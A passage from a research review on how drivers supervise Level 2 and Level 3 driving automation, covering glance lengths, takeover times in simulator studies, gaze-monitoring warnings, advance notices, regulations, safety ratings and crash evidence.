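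Drivers also get little chance to learn that their glances are too long. In manual driving, a driver who looks away for too long notices within seconds that the car has drifted towards the line. Under Level 2, drivers get this feedback only when the automation fails. If it failed, hypothetically, once in 100 hours, someone who used the system for five hours a week would meet a failure about every 20 weeks. They would usually be looking at the road when it happened, so their long glances would seem safe for months.

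For these reasons, the longer glances look like a sensible adjustment to easier steering but a poor one to supervising. The evidence is inconclusive because none of these studies measured whether the longer glances led to more danger. Ebel and colleagues suggest in their 2022 study that official limits on glances should vary with the level of automation, provided that drivers were similarly safe in all conditions, which is still in dispute.

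The most direct evidence would be crash and near-crash rates by how long drivers look away from the road, with the automation on and off. Klauer and others estimated in 2006 that looking away for more than 2 seconds doubles the risk of a crash, but that was well before Level 2 cars were sold. The increase could be smaller with Level 2 automation because it handles most situations, or larger because the driver is left with the ones it cannot handle. Crashes are rare, so such a study would need a very large fleet.

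Researchers could check whether drivers' glances at the screen get shorter where the automation is likely to fail. Speed and curvature are poor guides to where that is, and the Mercedes data did not include weather, daylight or traffic. A driver who understands the system should look up more often near faded lane markings, roadworks or a slip road with a lorry on it, even if the car is steering smoothly. If glances are as long there as anywhere else, drivers are adjusting to how easy the drive feels rather than to what the car can do. The time spent looking back at the road also matters, because a long glance at the screen is less worrying if the driver then watches the traffic for five seconds rather than half a second.

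Finally, researchers would have to take away drivers' choice of when to use the automation. A field trial could make the system unavailable on randomly chosen days and compare the same people on the same commute. If they looked at the touchscreen for just as long on days without the system, the difference in the Mercedes data would come mostly from when drivers choose to switch it on.

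## Taking back control

In most takeover experiments, which concern Level 3, the car sounds an alarm and the driver has a few seconds to respond. At Level 2, the car may give no signal, for instance because its sensors have missed a broken-down vehicle, and the driver has to notice the problem unaided.

Lu's (2020) Delft dissertation, *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, classifies transitions by whether they are necessary, who initiates them and who is in control afterwards. The automation initiates the transition when it issues a takeover request, but the driver must initiate it when the automation has not detected an obstacle. Lu also separates control from monitoring, since a driver can start watching the road again without touching the wheel. A Level 3 driver who has been reading has to resume both. A Level 2 driver should already be monitoring and only have to resume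 control, but one who is typing has to resume both without a signal.

Level 3 findings about what drivers do once they know they must act should mostly apply to Level 2. Putting down a phone, for example, takes as long in either car. Findings that depend on the takeover request do not apply. Researchers measure takeover time from the alarm, so it leaves out the time an unwarned driver needs to notice the problem. Drivers also learn from the alarm that the car cannot handle the situation, whereas drivers on the Swedish test track had to work this out themselves with the obstacle in view. However, a Level 2 driver who has been supervising properly already knows the traffic, and may respond faster than a Level 3 driver who has been reading.

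### The steps of a takeover

Wandtner combines several earlier accounts of the takeover into a series of steps. The table adds stopping the secondary task and shows what probably changes at Level 2.

| Step | What can delay it at Level 3 | At Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the need to act | Little, if the request is loud and clear | There may be no request |
| Stop the secondary task | Wanting to finish; having nowhere to put the device | The same |
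| Look at the road | A task that needs the eyes | The same |
| Return hands and feet | Holding something | The same, unless the hands are already on the wheel |
| Rebuild perception, comprehension and projection | Traffic that is hard to read | Less to rebuild if the driver has been supervising |
| Choose a manoeuvre | Mental load; an unfamiliar situation | The driver may also expect the car to act |
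| Carry it out and stabilise the car | Starting late, which calls for harder braking or steering | The same |

Some steps overlap. Drivers can reach for the wheel while they are still working out what is happening, but they cannot interpret the traffic before they look at it. Their hands may therefore be ready well before they understand the situation. The order can also vary. In one of Wandtner's experiments, 9 of 30 drivers who had been holding a tablet braked before they touched the wheel.

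Zeeb and others regard putting the hands back on the wheel as mostly a reflex. In a 2016 experiment, they found that writing an email, reading news or watching a video did not significantly delay this movement, but drivers who had been reading or watching kept their lane less well afterwards. In Wandtner's first study, typing did not delay the movement either, although drivers switched off the automation and began steering later. Measuring only when drivers put their hands back on the wheel would have made these tasks seem harmless.

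*Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to distinguish fast reactions from correct ones. Fifteen drivers sat at the console of a surgical robot that had been converted into a driving simulator. They could see the road only with their heads inside the console, and during 40 to 60 seconds of automated driving they kept their heads out and typed a text message. An alarm then sounded 3 seconds before the car reached a pedestrian, who had stepped into the road in two of the four scenarios and was safely on the pavement in the other two. The researchers penalised unnecessary braking, so a driver who braked quickly at every alarm would still have responded wrongly in half the scenarios.

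### How long it takes to understand the traffic

In 2017 Lu, Coster and de Winter measured how awareness grows with viewing time. Thirty-four people watched traffic videos lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, then rebuilt the scene on a screen, as in the later Delft experiment with hazards. Longer videos helped people place the right number of cars, but accuracy levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. According to the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), judging the cars' speeds took 20 seconds or more.

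These times are hard to apply directly to a takeover. The participants had no secondary task to put down and no car to control, which should have made the exercise easier. But they had to remember the whole scene, while a driver who only needs to brake may need to know about just one or two cars. In the experiment with hazards, people chose the right manoeuvre in only 75% of the hazardous scenes after watching for 9 seconds, so 9 seconds is not always enough even to choose a manoeuvre.

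Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The Department for Transport cites an average of about 3 seconds for drivers to resume control on real roads, 5 to 8 seconds after playing on a tablet, and about 12 seconds before drivers in a simulator felt secure enough to drive. Levendovics and colleagues give a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for takeovers without an immediate hazard. A driver could touch the wheel and feel ready without knowing how fast the car behind was approaching.

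Takeover times also depend on the experiment. In 2019 Zhang, de Winter and others reviewed 129 studies and found, according to Lu, that the urgency of the situation and the form of the request partly determined how fast drivers took over. Gold and others found that drivers react faster in more critical situations. A short or long average time may therefore reflect only how urgent the researchers made the situation.

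### The effect of complex traffic

In *Familiarity and Complexity during a Takeover in Highly Automated Driving*, Scharfe-Scherf and Russwinkel (2021) measured drivers' decisions separately from their movements. Twenty people played a quiz on a tablet in a simulated car travelling at 120 km/h. After each takeover request, they said their intended action aloud as soon as they had decided on it. Each driver went through six traffic situations three times.

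Decisions took 6.7 seconds on average. Each additional car that mattered for the manoeuvre added about 0.3 seconds, but the number of such cars explained only 2% of the variation. Decision time did not rise steadily, with drivers taking 7.4 seconds when no car mattered, 5.8 seconds when two did and 8.7 seconds when six did. Drivers with an empty lane to the right and nothing ahead to avoid may have been in no hurry.

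Familiarity explained slightly more, 5%. The average takeover time fell from 7.9 seconds the first time drivers met a situation to 5.7 seconds the third time. This matters for Level 2 because a driver may never have seen the automation fail in a particular way. Averages from experiments with repeated takeovers probably underestimate how long a first takeover takes.

*A Cognitive Model to Anticipate Variations of Situation Awareness and Attention* (Scharfe-Scherf, Wiese and Russwinkel, 2022) simulates the driver to explain such differences. It uses ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking that produces behaviour through a series of if-then rules. Each rule normally takes 50 milliseconds. For example, one rule applies when the simulated driver is choosing a manoeuvre, has seen a car ahead and has not yet checked the right lane. When several rules apply, the program picks one at random.

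The simulated driver looks wherever the following value is highest:

guidance value = relevance + salience − effort

Relevance is how much a place matters for the current goal and how often it changes, salience is how noticeable it is, and effort is how far the eyes have to move. A takeover request has high salience, so it draws the simulated driver's gaze from the secondary task. The simulation then continues as follows:

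1. The simulated driver moves the hands to the wheel, takes over, looks ahead and either brakes or accelerates.
2. If there is a car ahead, the simulated driver looks at it twice to see whether the gap is shrinking.
3. If the gap is shrinking, the decision is to overtake on the left. Otherwise, the simulated driver checks the right lane, moves there if it is free, and stays in lane if it is not.
4. Before changing lanes, the simulated driver checks a mirror, looks over the shoulder or does both.

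Physical control thus comes before most of the understanding, and the first press of a pedal is little more than a guess.

The model predicts that extra traffic delays a takeover only if that traffic is relevant to the manoeuvre. When staying in lane was the right choice, decisions took 5.94 seconds in light traffic and 5.95 in heavier traffic. When the right choice was to overtake, extra cars in the left lane did not delay the decision but delayed the lane change by about half a second. A slow car behind in the right lane had the largest effect, delaying the decision to move right by 3.6 seconds and the manoeuvre by 6.3.

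The comparison with the 20 drivers gives the model only modest support. Its average times were fairly close to theirs in most situations but matched poorly in the two where complexity should have mattered most. In the earlier paper, which timed decisions slightly differently, drivers decided to move right somewhat sooner with a slow car behind (6.5 seconds) than without one (7.4). They took 8.7 seconds to decide before overtaking in heavy traffic, while the simulated driver took 4.8.

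Real drivers' decision times also varied much more than the simulated driver's. In the easiest situation, they ranged from 0.7 to 12.4 seconds, compared with 4.6 to 6.5 in the simulation. Real drivers chose wrongly in 13 of 360 takeovers, and the simulated driver in 42. Scharfe-Scherf and colleagues did not include projection or learning in their model, and their simulated driver cannot reconsider a decision. A car that used this model to estimate whether its driver was ready would often be wrong.

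### The UK simulator study

The Department for Transport wanted to know which activities people could safely do in a car that drives itself until it prompts them to take over. Under the United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, the person has at least 10 seconds to respond before the car stops safely. Researchers recruited 97 people for simulator drives at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University. Each person had eight automated drives of two to four minutes, six with a secondary task and two without. A beep and a visual alert then signalled them to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe.

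In half the drives, the car was approaching roadworks at 68 mph and the driver had to slow down. In the other half, a traffic jam was clearing and the driver had to speed up from 37 mph.

| Secondary task | Mean takeover time, Loughborough | Mean takeover time, UCL | Fully stopped the task, Loughborough | Fully stopped the task, UCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris on a handheld phone | 5.3 s | 4.6 s | 83% | 12% |
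| Film on a mounted phone | 4.6 s | 4.3 s | 44% | 16% |
| Word search or sudoku | 4.7 s | 4.4 s | 83% | 80% |
| Magazine | 4.5 s | 4.3 s | over 90% | over 90% |
| Pretending to eat popcorn | 4.6 s | 4.0 s | 79% | 81% |
| Drinking water | 3.9 s | 3.1 s | 88% | 88% |
| None, traffic jam clearing | 3.2 s | 3.1 s | – | – |
| None, roadworks | 3.6 s | 3.1 s | – | – |

The average takeover times are well within 10 seconds, but individual times ranged from 0.7 to 24.4 seconds. The report's summary says that people took over faster after using a phone because many did not fully stop using it. This contradicts the report's own averages, which were longest for the handheld phone at both sites.

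The two sites also returned control differently, which is a reason for caution. At UCL, participants regained control as soon as they used the wheel or pedals. At Loughborough, they had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher gave them control, which may have encouraged them to put things away first. "Fully stopped" was also a strict standard for the many participants who put the phone on the passenger seat but could not silence the game. They kept glancing at the phone, and some tried again to switch the game off while driving.

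Most participants took over before they had learned much about the surrounding traffic. Between the takeover request and the end of 30 seconds of manual driving, they looked at the road ahead for 22 to 24 seconds on average, but at the rear-view mirror for only a quarter of a second and the right-hand mirror for about a third of a second. Five people never checked a mirror on any drive. Neither scenario required a lane change, so drivers had less reason to use the side mirror, but drivers slowing for roadworks should still know what is behind them.

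The researchers also used changes in speed as a sign of comprehension. About 17% of UCL participants and 10% of Loughborough participants failed to reach the target speed, which suggests they missed the reason for the takeover or did not respond to it. The secondary tasks were probably not to blame, since at the roadworks UCL participants took 19.0 seconds to slow down after using the handheld phone and 18.9 seconds after doing nothing. The tasks had no significant effect on lane keeping or self-rated awareness either.

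The study therefore gives better evidence of how untidily people take over than of which activities are safe. It also included no emergencies. Taking 5 seconds to take over matters little before planned roadworks, but could cause a crash if a Level 2 car fails to detect an obstacle.

### Handheld tasks and mental load

Wandtner's second study did involve emergencies. Thirty drivers travelled at 120 km/h in a simulated Level 3 car. Five times, they came over a hilltop to find broken-down cars blocking their lane and a line of traffic in the lane to the left. The takeover request came 6 seconds before the car would have reached the broken-down cars, and drivers had to brake hard within 4 seconds to avoid a collision.

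Before four of the five takeovers, the drivers repeated short sentences. They heard each sentence and spoke it, read it and spoke it, typed it on a mounted tablet, or typed it on a tablet they were holding. These versions were meant to differ as little as possible apart from the senses and movements they used. Before the fifth takeover, the drivers had no task.

Drivers took longest to return their hands to the wheel when they were holding the tablet. Thirteen drivers kept the tablet in one hand while they took over with the other, 12 dropped it onto their thighs and 5 put it on the passenger seat. The type of task also affected braking times, but less clearly, and no two conditions differed significantly. There were 20 collisions in 150 takeovers: 7 with the handheld tablet, 4 in each of the other two visual conditions, 4 with no task and 1 after listening and speaking. Eleven of the 20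 happened the first time a driver faced the situation.

Most drivers seemed to know which tasks were risky. The task stayed available after the takeover request for half of them. Ten of these 15 carried on listening and speaking throughout, but none carried on typing on the handheld tablet without a break. For the other drivers, the task shut down when the request came. They got their hands back on the wheel sooner, but did not brake sooner or have fewer collisions.

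The third study tested mental load with 14 drivers. They listened and spoke, typed on a handheld tablet, or typed each word with its letters in alphabetical order, so that "drive" became "deirv". Sorting the letters did not delay the drivers' hands any more than ordinary typing did. Average braking time rose from 2.24 seconds with ordinary typing to 2.52 with sorting, but the overall effect of task was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). This fits the idea that occupying the hands delays physical readiness and mental load delays the decision, although 14 drivers are too few to establish it.

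Wandtner also varied the warning time in this study. Drivers given 8 seconds reacted no later than those given 6 but braked less hard, with a maximum deceleration of 5.6 metres per second squared instead of 7.6. In the fourth study, typing again delayed takeovers that came without notice, even though Wandtner had made the spoken task about as mentally demanding. Where roadworks closed the lane, drivers who had been typing braked harder and finished changing lanes after 6.1 seconds, compared with 5.5 after the spoken task.

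Across the three studies, typing on a handheld tablet delayed the average takeover by only 0.2 to 0.45 seconds compared with the spoken task. The slowest drivers matter more for safety. In the third study, one in ten takeovers after typing took 4 seconds or longer. The deceleration needed to stop in time is the square of the speed divided by twice the remaining distance. At 120 km/h, with a stationary car 200 metres ahead, this gives:

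| Braking begins after | Distance left | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.24 s (average after typing) | 125 m | 4.4 m/s² |
| 4.0 s (slowest tenth) | 67 m | 8.3 m/s² |
| 3.74 s (average, plus 1.5 s before looking up) | 75 m | 7.4 m/s² |
| 5.5 s (slowest tenth, plus 1.5 s before looking up) | 17 m | 33 m/s² |

The last two rows represent a Level 2 driver who gets no request to take over and looks up from the phone 1.5 seconds after the obstacle comes into view. The average driver can still stop by braking hard, but the slower driver would have to brake at 33 metres per second squared, which no ordinary car can do. The example assumes that seeing the obstacle prompts the driver as well as an alarm would. This is optimistic if the driver expects the car to brake, but it may be pessimistic for drivers who look up often and have kept track of the traffic.

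Road type may matter as much as the task a driver was doing before the takeover. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, had 18 drivers take over from a simulated Level 3 car on a highway and on urban roads. Beforehand, the drivers listened to music, watched a video, or read news and summarised it aloud. Takeovers were slower on urban roads (d = 0.68, a fairly large difference within drivers) and slower after reading than after music (d = 0.50), but only 12 drivers had valid data for these comparisons. In a simple paired test on these figures, only the road difference would be significant at the 5% level. Liu and colleagues conclude that summarising news caused the longest delays, but on urban roads the average delay was slightly longer after the video.

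### Advance notice

A driver given 6 seconds' notice to take over has to stop any other task immediately, while a driver given a minute can decide when to stop. In his Level 3 version of the planning, decision and control model, Wandtner places this choice at the decision level, where drivers should take up a task only if they can finish it while the automation is still available. They therefore need to know how much time is left.

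His fourth study compared ways of telling drivers about an upcoming takeover. Thirty-six drivers, in three groups of 12, each went through eight takeovers. Half were predictable, as if the car had map data or information from other vehicles. All three groups had a screen that showed these takeovers from 5 km away, or about two and a half minutes. The first group had only this preview until the 6-second request. The second also heard a spoken notice a minute ahead, which gave the reason and asked them to take back control. The third heard the same notice, and heard it again after 30 seconds if they were still typing.

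The preview alone did little to make drivers stop typing. When drivers were typing on the approach to a broken-down car, about 40% of the first group, who had only the preview, were still typing when the request to take back control came. In the two groups that also heard a spoken notice, half the drivers stopped typing within 15 seconds of the notice. Only one driver in the second group was still typing at the request, and everyone in the third had stopped about 14 seconds before the request would have come. A preview helps only drivers who look at it and work out what it means for their task, whereas a spoken notice prompts them to decide whether to stop.

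Given the extra time, some drivers took over immediately, while others waited until just before the automated section ended. Drivers also tended to watch the road more after the notice, even with the automation still on, so waiting was not necessarily careless. They were less willing to give up the spoken task. More than half continued it through the takeover at the broken-down car, and several switched to manual driving without stopping it.

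The third group also had automatic braking for one of the emergencies that came without notice. Most of these drivers reacted quickly, but 4 of the 12 let the car brake. Three of the four had looked up and put their hands on the wheel. The fourth glanced at the road once and went back to typing. Automatic braking prevented a collision in this case, but it could teach drivers that they don't need to respond.

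A car can also give advance notice by asking the driver only to monitor the road. In a simulator experiment that Lu describes, 41 drivers approached zebra crossings in an automated car. In one condition, the car asked them to monitor the road 12 seconds before each crossing. If pedestrians then stepped out, it issued a takeover request 5 seconds before a collision would occur. In the other condition, drivers got only the takeover request. With the earlier request, drivers looked at the road sooner, took over better, and reported less workload and more trust.

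A request to watch the road could also help at Level 2, because the car can make it without detecting the obstacle itself. The car needs only the locations where trouble is likely, such as crossings, roadworks and slip roads, and a map can supply many of these.

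## Helping and requiring drivers to supervise

Several measures could keep a Level 2 driver supervising, including requests to watch the road. Some are meant to change the driver's general policy on secondary tasks (planning), some affect the choice to start one (decision), and others act on a driver who is already looking away (control). Sorting them this way helps because a measure can work at one level and do harm at another.

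Many of the tests come from *Level 2 hands-off* (2023), a project that the German car industry's association commissioned from fka, an engineering company in Aachen. fka and its partners asked whether drivers could safely supervise with both hands off the wheel if a camera checked where they were looking. They surveyed 112 American users of Level 2 systems and ran a road trial near Munich and four simulator studies. The association's members make cars with these systems, and the studies covered only short periods of use, so some caution about the favourable conclusions is warranted.

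### Planning: what drivers believe they may do

Training and honest descriptions can correct false beliefs about what the car does, and many drivers seem to need them. Only 20% of people in fka's survey said they knew about the limitations described in the owner's manual. Drivers understood their role well in the road trial and the simulator studies, where everyone first got a short standard introduction.

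However, drivers who know the rule don't always act on it. Most drivers on the Swedish test track had been told that the car would not brake for certain obstacles, and some still crashed.

Drivers also learn the rule from what the car allows. In one of fka's simulator studies, a system that required hands on the wheel waited 15 seconds before warning a driver who had let go. After using it, drivers agreed less strongly than before that they had to keep a hand on the wheel. In the survey, 14 of the 55 people whose cars required contact with the wheel said that the car did not enforce this. A strict rule in the manual probably achieves little if the car lets drivers break it.

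The legal rule may matter less than it appears for a similar reason. When fka reported in January 2023, Germany did not allow hands-free supervision, while some American cars already offered it. Yet American drivers with hands-free systems said they kept some contact with the wheel about 70% of the time, and those with hands-on systems said they had none 8% of the time.

Drivers then loosen the policy with experience. Users of both kinds of system reported paying slightly less attention to driving as they got used to the car, and slightly more to other things. Of the 49 who explained why their attention had changed, 23 said they had come to trust the system more. Twelve said they had learned when it needed more or less attention, which would be good self-regulation if they were right. A single lesson at the dealership can't do much about a change that happens over months. fka recommends that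 the car remind drivers of their duties at least the first time they switch the system on after each start. This takes little effort, though people tend to stop reading a message they see every morning.

### Decision: locking tasks and showing what lies ahead

A car can lock parts of its own touchscreen while it is moving, but it can't lock a phone. In Wandtner's experiment, shutting down the tablet at the takeover request did not reduce collisions. Locking a task before the driver starts it should help more.

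The car can also restrict the automation. fka recommends that the automation switch on only in the conditions it was designed for, and only if the driver is attentive. If the driver repeatedly ignores warnings until the car demands that they take control, the system should become unavailable for a while. This gives the driver a reason to ignore the next text message. fka based the recommendation on a review of American systems, not on an experiment, so the effect on drivers' behaviour is uncertain. Restricting the automation could also add risk, since a driver who loses it may keep texting while steering by hand.

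To choose a good moment for a task, drivers need to know what the car is doing now. In one simulator study, 58 people used either a system with intermediate modes, in which the car might control only the speed, or one that was either on or off. Questionnaire answers showed no significant difference in how well the two groups understood their system, but in interviews some of those with intermediate modes were unsure what the car was doing. In the road trial, fka attributed one dangerous deactivation to a driver confusing the modes.

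Drivers also need to know what is coming. Advance notice of a takeover can help them stop a task in time, but it interrupts them. In *Buzz Buzz*, a Rice University thesis, Pandey (2021) tested a way to inform people without interrupting them. Students played a phone game in front of a video of a car driving itself at Level 4. Half of them wore an armband with two vibrating units, which signalled each event 25 seconds ahead. It had a different vibration pattern for an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road and a closed road. The screen then went blank and the students answered questions about the situation. Those without an armband answered just before the car would have begun to react.

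Of the 134 students analysed, those with the armband identified an average of 4.33 of the five situations, compared with 3.25 for those without it. Both groups did about equally well in the game, but students with the armband looked up only 36 times in 16 minutes of driving, compared with 134 for the others.

The students had practised the patterns for ten minutes, so naming the situation mainly shows that they could decode a signal. Separate questions tested perception, comprehension and projection. On each of these, the armband helped significantly in only one or two of the five situations, although few students answered any one question. The roadworks pattern felt like one of the others and brought no clear benefit.

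Pandey counts fewer looks at the road as a success. They are harmless at Level 4 but would be a serious drawback at Level 2, where the driver must watch for anything the car misses. The armband can signal only what the car has detected or a map already includes. A student who had learned to wait for the buzz would have had no reason to look up for a lorry that the sensors had missed. The cues gave drivers better information for the decision level but eliminated most of their control glances.

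### Control: how a car turns gaze into a warning

Older systems check only whether the driver is touching the wheel. Newer ones add a camera that measures the direction of the driver's head or eyes. Software assigns each measurement to an area, such as the road, a mirror or the touchscreen, and starts a timer when the driver looks away from the areas that matter for driving. The camera also checks the eyelids, since a sleeping driver may be facing the road. When the timer passes a threshold, the car warns the driver, and it escalates if nothing changes. fka recommends these limits:

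| Latest time after looking away | What the car does | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Asks the driver to look at the road, with a visual signal and usually a sound or vibration | 167 m |
| 8 s | Asks for hands on the wheel as well, with a sound | 267 m |
| 13 s | Asks the driver to take control | 433 m |

If the driver still does nothing, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on.

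The timer has to reset once the driver has looked back at the road for long enough. fka suggests a minimum of 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, depending on the situation. If a car accepts half a second, a driver who repeatedly looks at a phone for 4.5 seconds and then at the road for 0.5 seconds will never get a warning, despite spending 90% of the time looking at the phone and travelling 150 metres during each look at it. fka therefore advises carmakers to consider the pattern of glances as well as the latest glance.

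Most of the longer glances that worried researchers in the Mercedes data also fall below a 5-second threshold. An emergency like the one on the Swedish test track, which left drivers about 3 seconds, could be over before the first warning. Gaze monitoring of this kind limits how long a driver can look away from the road, but it can't ensure that the driver is looking when something happens.

fka compared warning thresholds of 3 and 5 seconds in a simulator. With the 3-second threshold, drivers made fewer glances longer than 2 seconds, but they spent about the same share of time looking at the road and handled critical situations no better. They also tended to think the warnings came too early. Drivers who find a system annoying may stop using it or look for ways around it, so fka chose 5 seconds.

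### What the warnings achieved

In the first simulator study, drivers with hands-free automation and gaze monitoring spent more of their time looking at the road, and made fewer very long glances away, than drivers with hands-on automation and a wheel sensor. But when the researchers encouraged people to do a visual task, those with gaze monitoring made more glances away from the road of over 2 seconds. They may have adapted to the gaze monitor's timer by looking away more often for periods too short to set it off.

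fka also counted collisions across the simulator studies. In a "cut-out", the car ahead moves aside and reveals an obstacle, much as on the Swedish track. In a lane drift, the automation fails silently and the car heads towards the barrier.

| Situation | Hands-on, wheel sensor | Hands-free, gaze monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks or end of lane | 5 of 116 | 2 of 133 |
| Cut-out | 1 of 60 | 5 of 97 |
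| Lane drift | 0 of 77 | 1 of 74 |
| Total | 6 of 253 | 8 of 304 |

The totals are 2.4% and 2.6%, so there is no sign that hands-free driving was more dangerous overall. The difference in cut-outs could easily be due to chance, but a delay in reaching the wheel should matter most in that situation, and fka advises care with events that require sudden steering. Most of the roadworks collisions were hypothetical, because the car braked by itself and the researchers counted a collision if the driver had not stepped in.

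The two groups also differed in how they were monitored. Drivers with their hands free had a camera checking their gaze, while the others had only a sensor in the wheel, so a benefit from the camera could have offset any harm from letting go. A study that monitored gaze in both groups would separate these effects, and might well favour keeping hands on the wheel. These figures also don't show whether either arrangement is as safe as driving manually, which only one of the simulator studies examined.

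The one lane-drift collision illustrates that a camera can miss a driver's failure to understand what the car is doing, even when the driver responds to a warning. Shortly before the car began to drift, it prompted the driver to look at the road. The driver took hold of the wheel but glanced up too briefly to notice the barrier approaching. In another collision, at the end of a lane, the driver apparently misunderstood a request to take control and looked at the road only after the request had gone. Frequent reminders can make that mistake more likely if they resemble the urgent request.

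The camera, like other ways of measuring gaze, cannot show what the driver understands or expects. Requiring a longer look would detect a driver who glanced up too briefly, but not one who watches a rubbish bag in the lane and expects the car to steer round it.

### Asking questions and reading the body

One way to help drivers comprehend the traffic around them is to ask them about it. In a study by Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng of NC State University, a simulated Level 2 car beeped and showed a text question, such as whether the vehicle behind was following at a safe distance. To answer, the driver had to look at the traffic and interpret it. In other drives, the questions were about everyday matters, such as breakfast, or there were no questions. Each of the 24 participants made six drives, covering the three conditions with and without a takeover notification, and had to take over in every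 drive.

Drivers who were free to choose their own secondary tasks monitored the road and took over best when answering questions about driving. Questions about breakfast also helped somewhat, which Feng attributes to relief from boredom. Mishler and Chen similarly found that an occasional unrelated task slowed the decline in vigilance.

A second group of 24 could earn money by solving anagrams on a phone, and for them the questions made almost no difference. Because the money and the difficulty of the anagrams changed together, it is hard to tell which was responsible. The questions improved control for drivers who were mildly disengaged but did little for those who most needed help. Drivers also have to read a text message to answer each question, and a question every few minutes could become tiresome on a long journey.

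Other researchers hope to infer the driver's state from wearable sensors. For *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals* (2026), Fernandez-Matellan, Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues recorded four men in a Level 2 car on real roads, using a wristband that measured pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and wrist movement. A program then sorted 30-second stretches of the data into four classes: resting in the parked car, driving manually, using the automation with the head or eyes in prescribed positions, and using it during lane changes or sudden loud noises.

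The researchers tested the program on one driver. It was right 60% of the time when trained on his other drives, and 50% when trained on the other three men. Always guessing the most common class, manual driving, would have been right about 36% of the time, so the wristband data helped somewhat to distinguish the classes. But the program often confused the two automated classes, the only ones that matter for supervision.

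A more basic problem is that two of the classes, the one for prescribed head and eye positions and the one with lane changes and noises, mix stretches in which the driver was looking at the road with stretches in which he was not. Even a perfect program would therefore not have revealed whether he was supervising. Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues state clearly that their classes describe the staged situations and do not measure awareness or distraction. They also gave the driver no feedback, so the study improved none of the three levels. The method takes a lot of data, and only nine of the 26 drives recorded with this man were usable. At 120 km/h a car travels a kilometre in 30 seconds, so a 30-second stretch is far too long for catching a missed obstacle, though it might be short enough for detecting a driver who is slowly getting drowsy.

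### Rules and ratings

Regulators have concentrated on the control level. UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, requires systems that help with both steering and speed to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to escalate warnings if not. In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for such systems that also included driver monitoring. In the United States, the main pressure has come from safety investigations. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more warnings, and in April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked.

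Ratings can also influence the other levels. Since 2020 Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, has graded assistance systems on how well they keep the driver engaged as well as on how much they help. It also grades how the manufacturer describes the system, which is a planning measure. In March 2024 the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the US rated the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. It looked for monitoring of both gaze and hands, rapidly escalating warnings, and a lockout for drivers who ignore them. A lockout affects the decision to start a task as well as the control glances during it.

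The better-known American ratings do not include driver monitoring. To earn the insurers' top award, a car needs good crash-test results, acceptable headlights and effective automatic braking for vehicles and pedestrians, according to IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026). The government's programme has eight tests of driver assistance, which cover automatic braking, lane keeping, blind spots and the related warnings. FenderBender's *2026 Tesla Y is First Vehicle to Pass new NHTSA ADAS Benchmark* lists them. A car could therefore earn the award and pass all eight tests while doing little to keep its driver supervising. The Tesla Model Y has done both, but those results don't show how good its monitoring is. The equipment these ratings cover is valuable because it helps after self-regulation has failed, but a buyer could easily mistake the award for a judgement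 on the automation.

### Crash evidence

In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. According to Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, the institute also thinks that some driver-assistance systems may increase distraction. In WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, is more hopeful. He says that partial automation can have a safety benefit but worries that it will enable risky behaviour and distraction.

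Harkey's view is compatible with the 2024 finding. The automation may prevent some crashes, for example by keeping a safe gap, while distraction causes others. If these effects roughly cancel out, the overall effect would be near zero, and better monitoring could produce a net benefit. Alternatively, both effects may be small.

Harkey names automatic emergency braking as one of the most effective features. Cars with partial automation usually have it too, so a simple comparison with older cars would credit the automation with preventing crashes that emergency braking prevented. The comparison is also harder because drivers tend to use partial automation on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per kilometre anyway.

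NHTSA collects reports of crashes involving Level 2 systems, but these can't be used to calculate a crash rate without the distance people drove with the systems on. The insurers' overall results also don't separate cars that monitor gaze from cars that only sense a hand on the wheel. The evidence for driver monitoring therefore still comes mainly from experiments that measure where people look and how they respond, rather than from a demonstrated reduction in crashes.

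### Whether the supervisor's role asks too much

fka's conclusion is that good monitoring makes supervision workable, even without hands on the wheel. Drivers watched the road, usually responded to the first warning, and moved their hands closer to the wheel when they expected to need it. On this view, earlier studies found hands-free driving dangerous because the cars had no camera to keep drivers watching.

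Critics of the supervisor's role can accept all of this and still object that people are bad at watching for rare events, that vigilance declines, and that a driver who has seen the car cope many times will expect it to cope again. A camera addresses the first problem and perhaps part of the second, but it does nothing to change what the driver expects.

Much of the dispute is therefore about whether drivers fail because they look away or because they stop expecting to act. fka found no clear sign of false expectations, and its hands-free drivers got through 92 of 97 cut-outs. But those drivers faced several critical events in a short time, so they would have learned that the automation can fail. The drivers on the Swedish track faced only one surprise, after a long smooth drive, and most of those who crashed had expected the car to act. An ordinary owner may go for months without a surprise,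 so the Swedish result seems the better guide to long-term use.

fka's own survey points the same way, since experienced users reported paying less attention. And if prompts stop working once a task is absorbing enough, a driver with a good reason to look at the phone may defeat the gentler kinds of help.

Shared control is one alternative that gives the driver more to do. The driver keeps steering while the car applies force to the wheel to guide them. Pandey describes an experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers had 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle. They hit it 21% of the time when steering alone and 15% with working guidance. When the guidance malfunctioned, they hit it 65% of the time, while full automation with the same fault hit it every time. Shared control keeps the driver's hands and eyes coordinated, but it doesn't provide the relief that people buy these systems for, and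 bad guidance can still mislead the driver.

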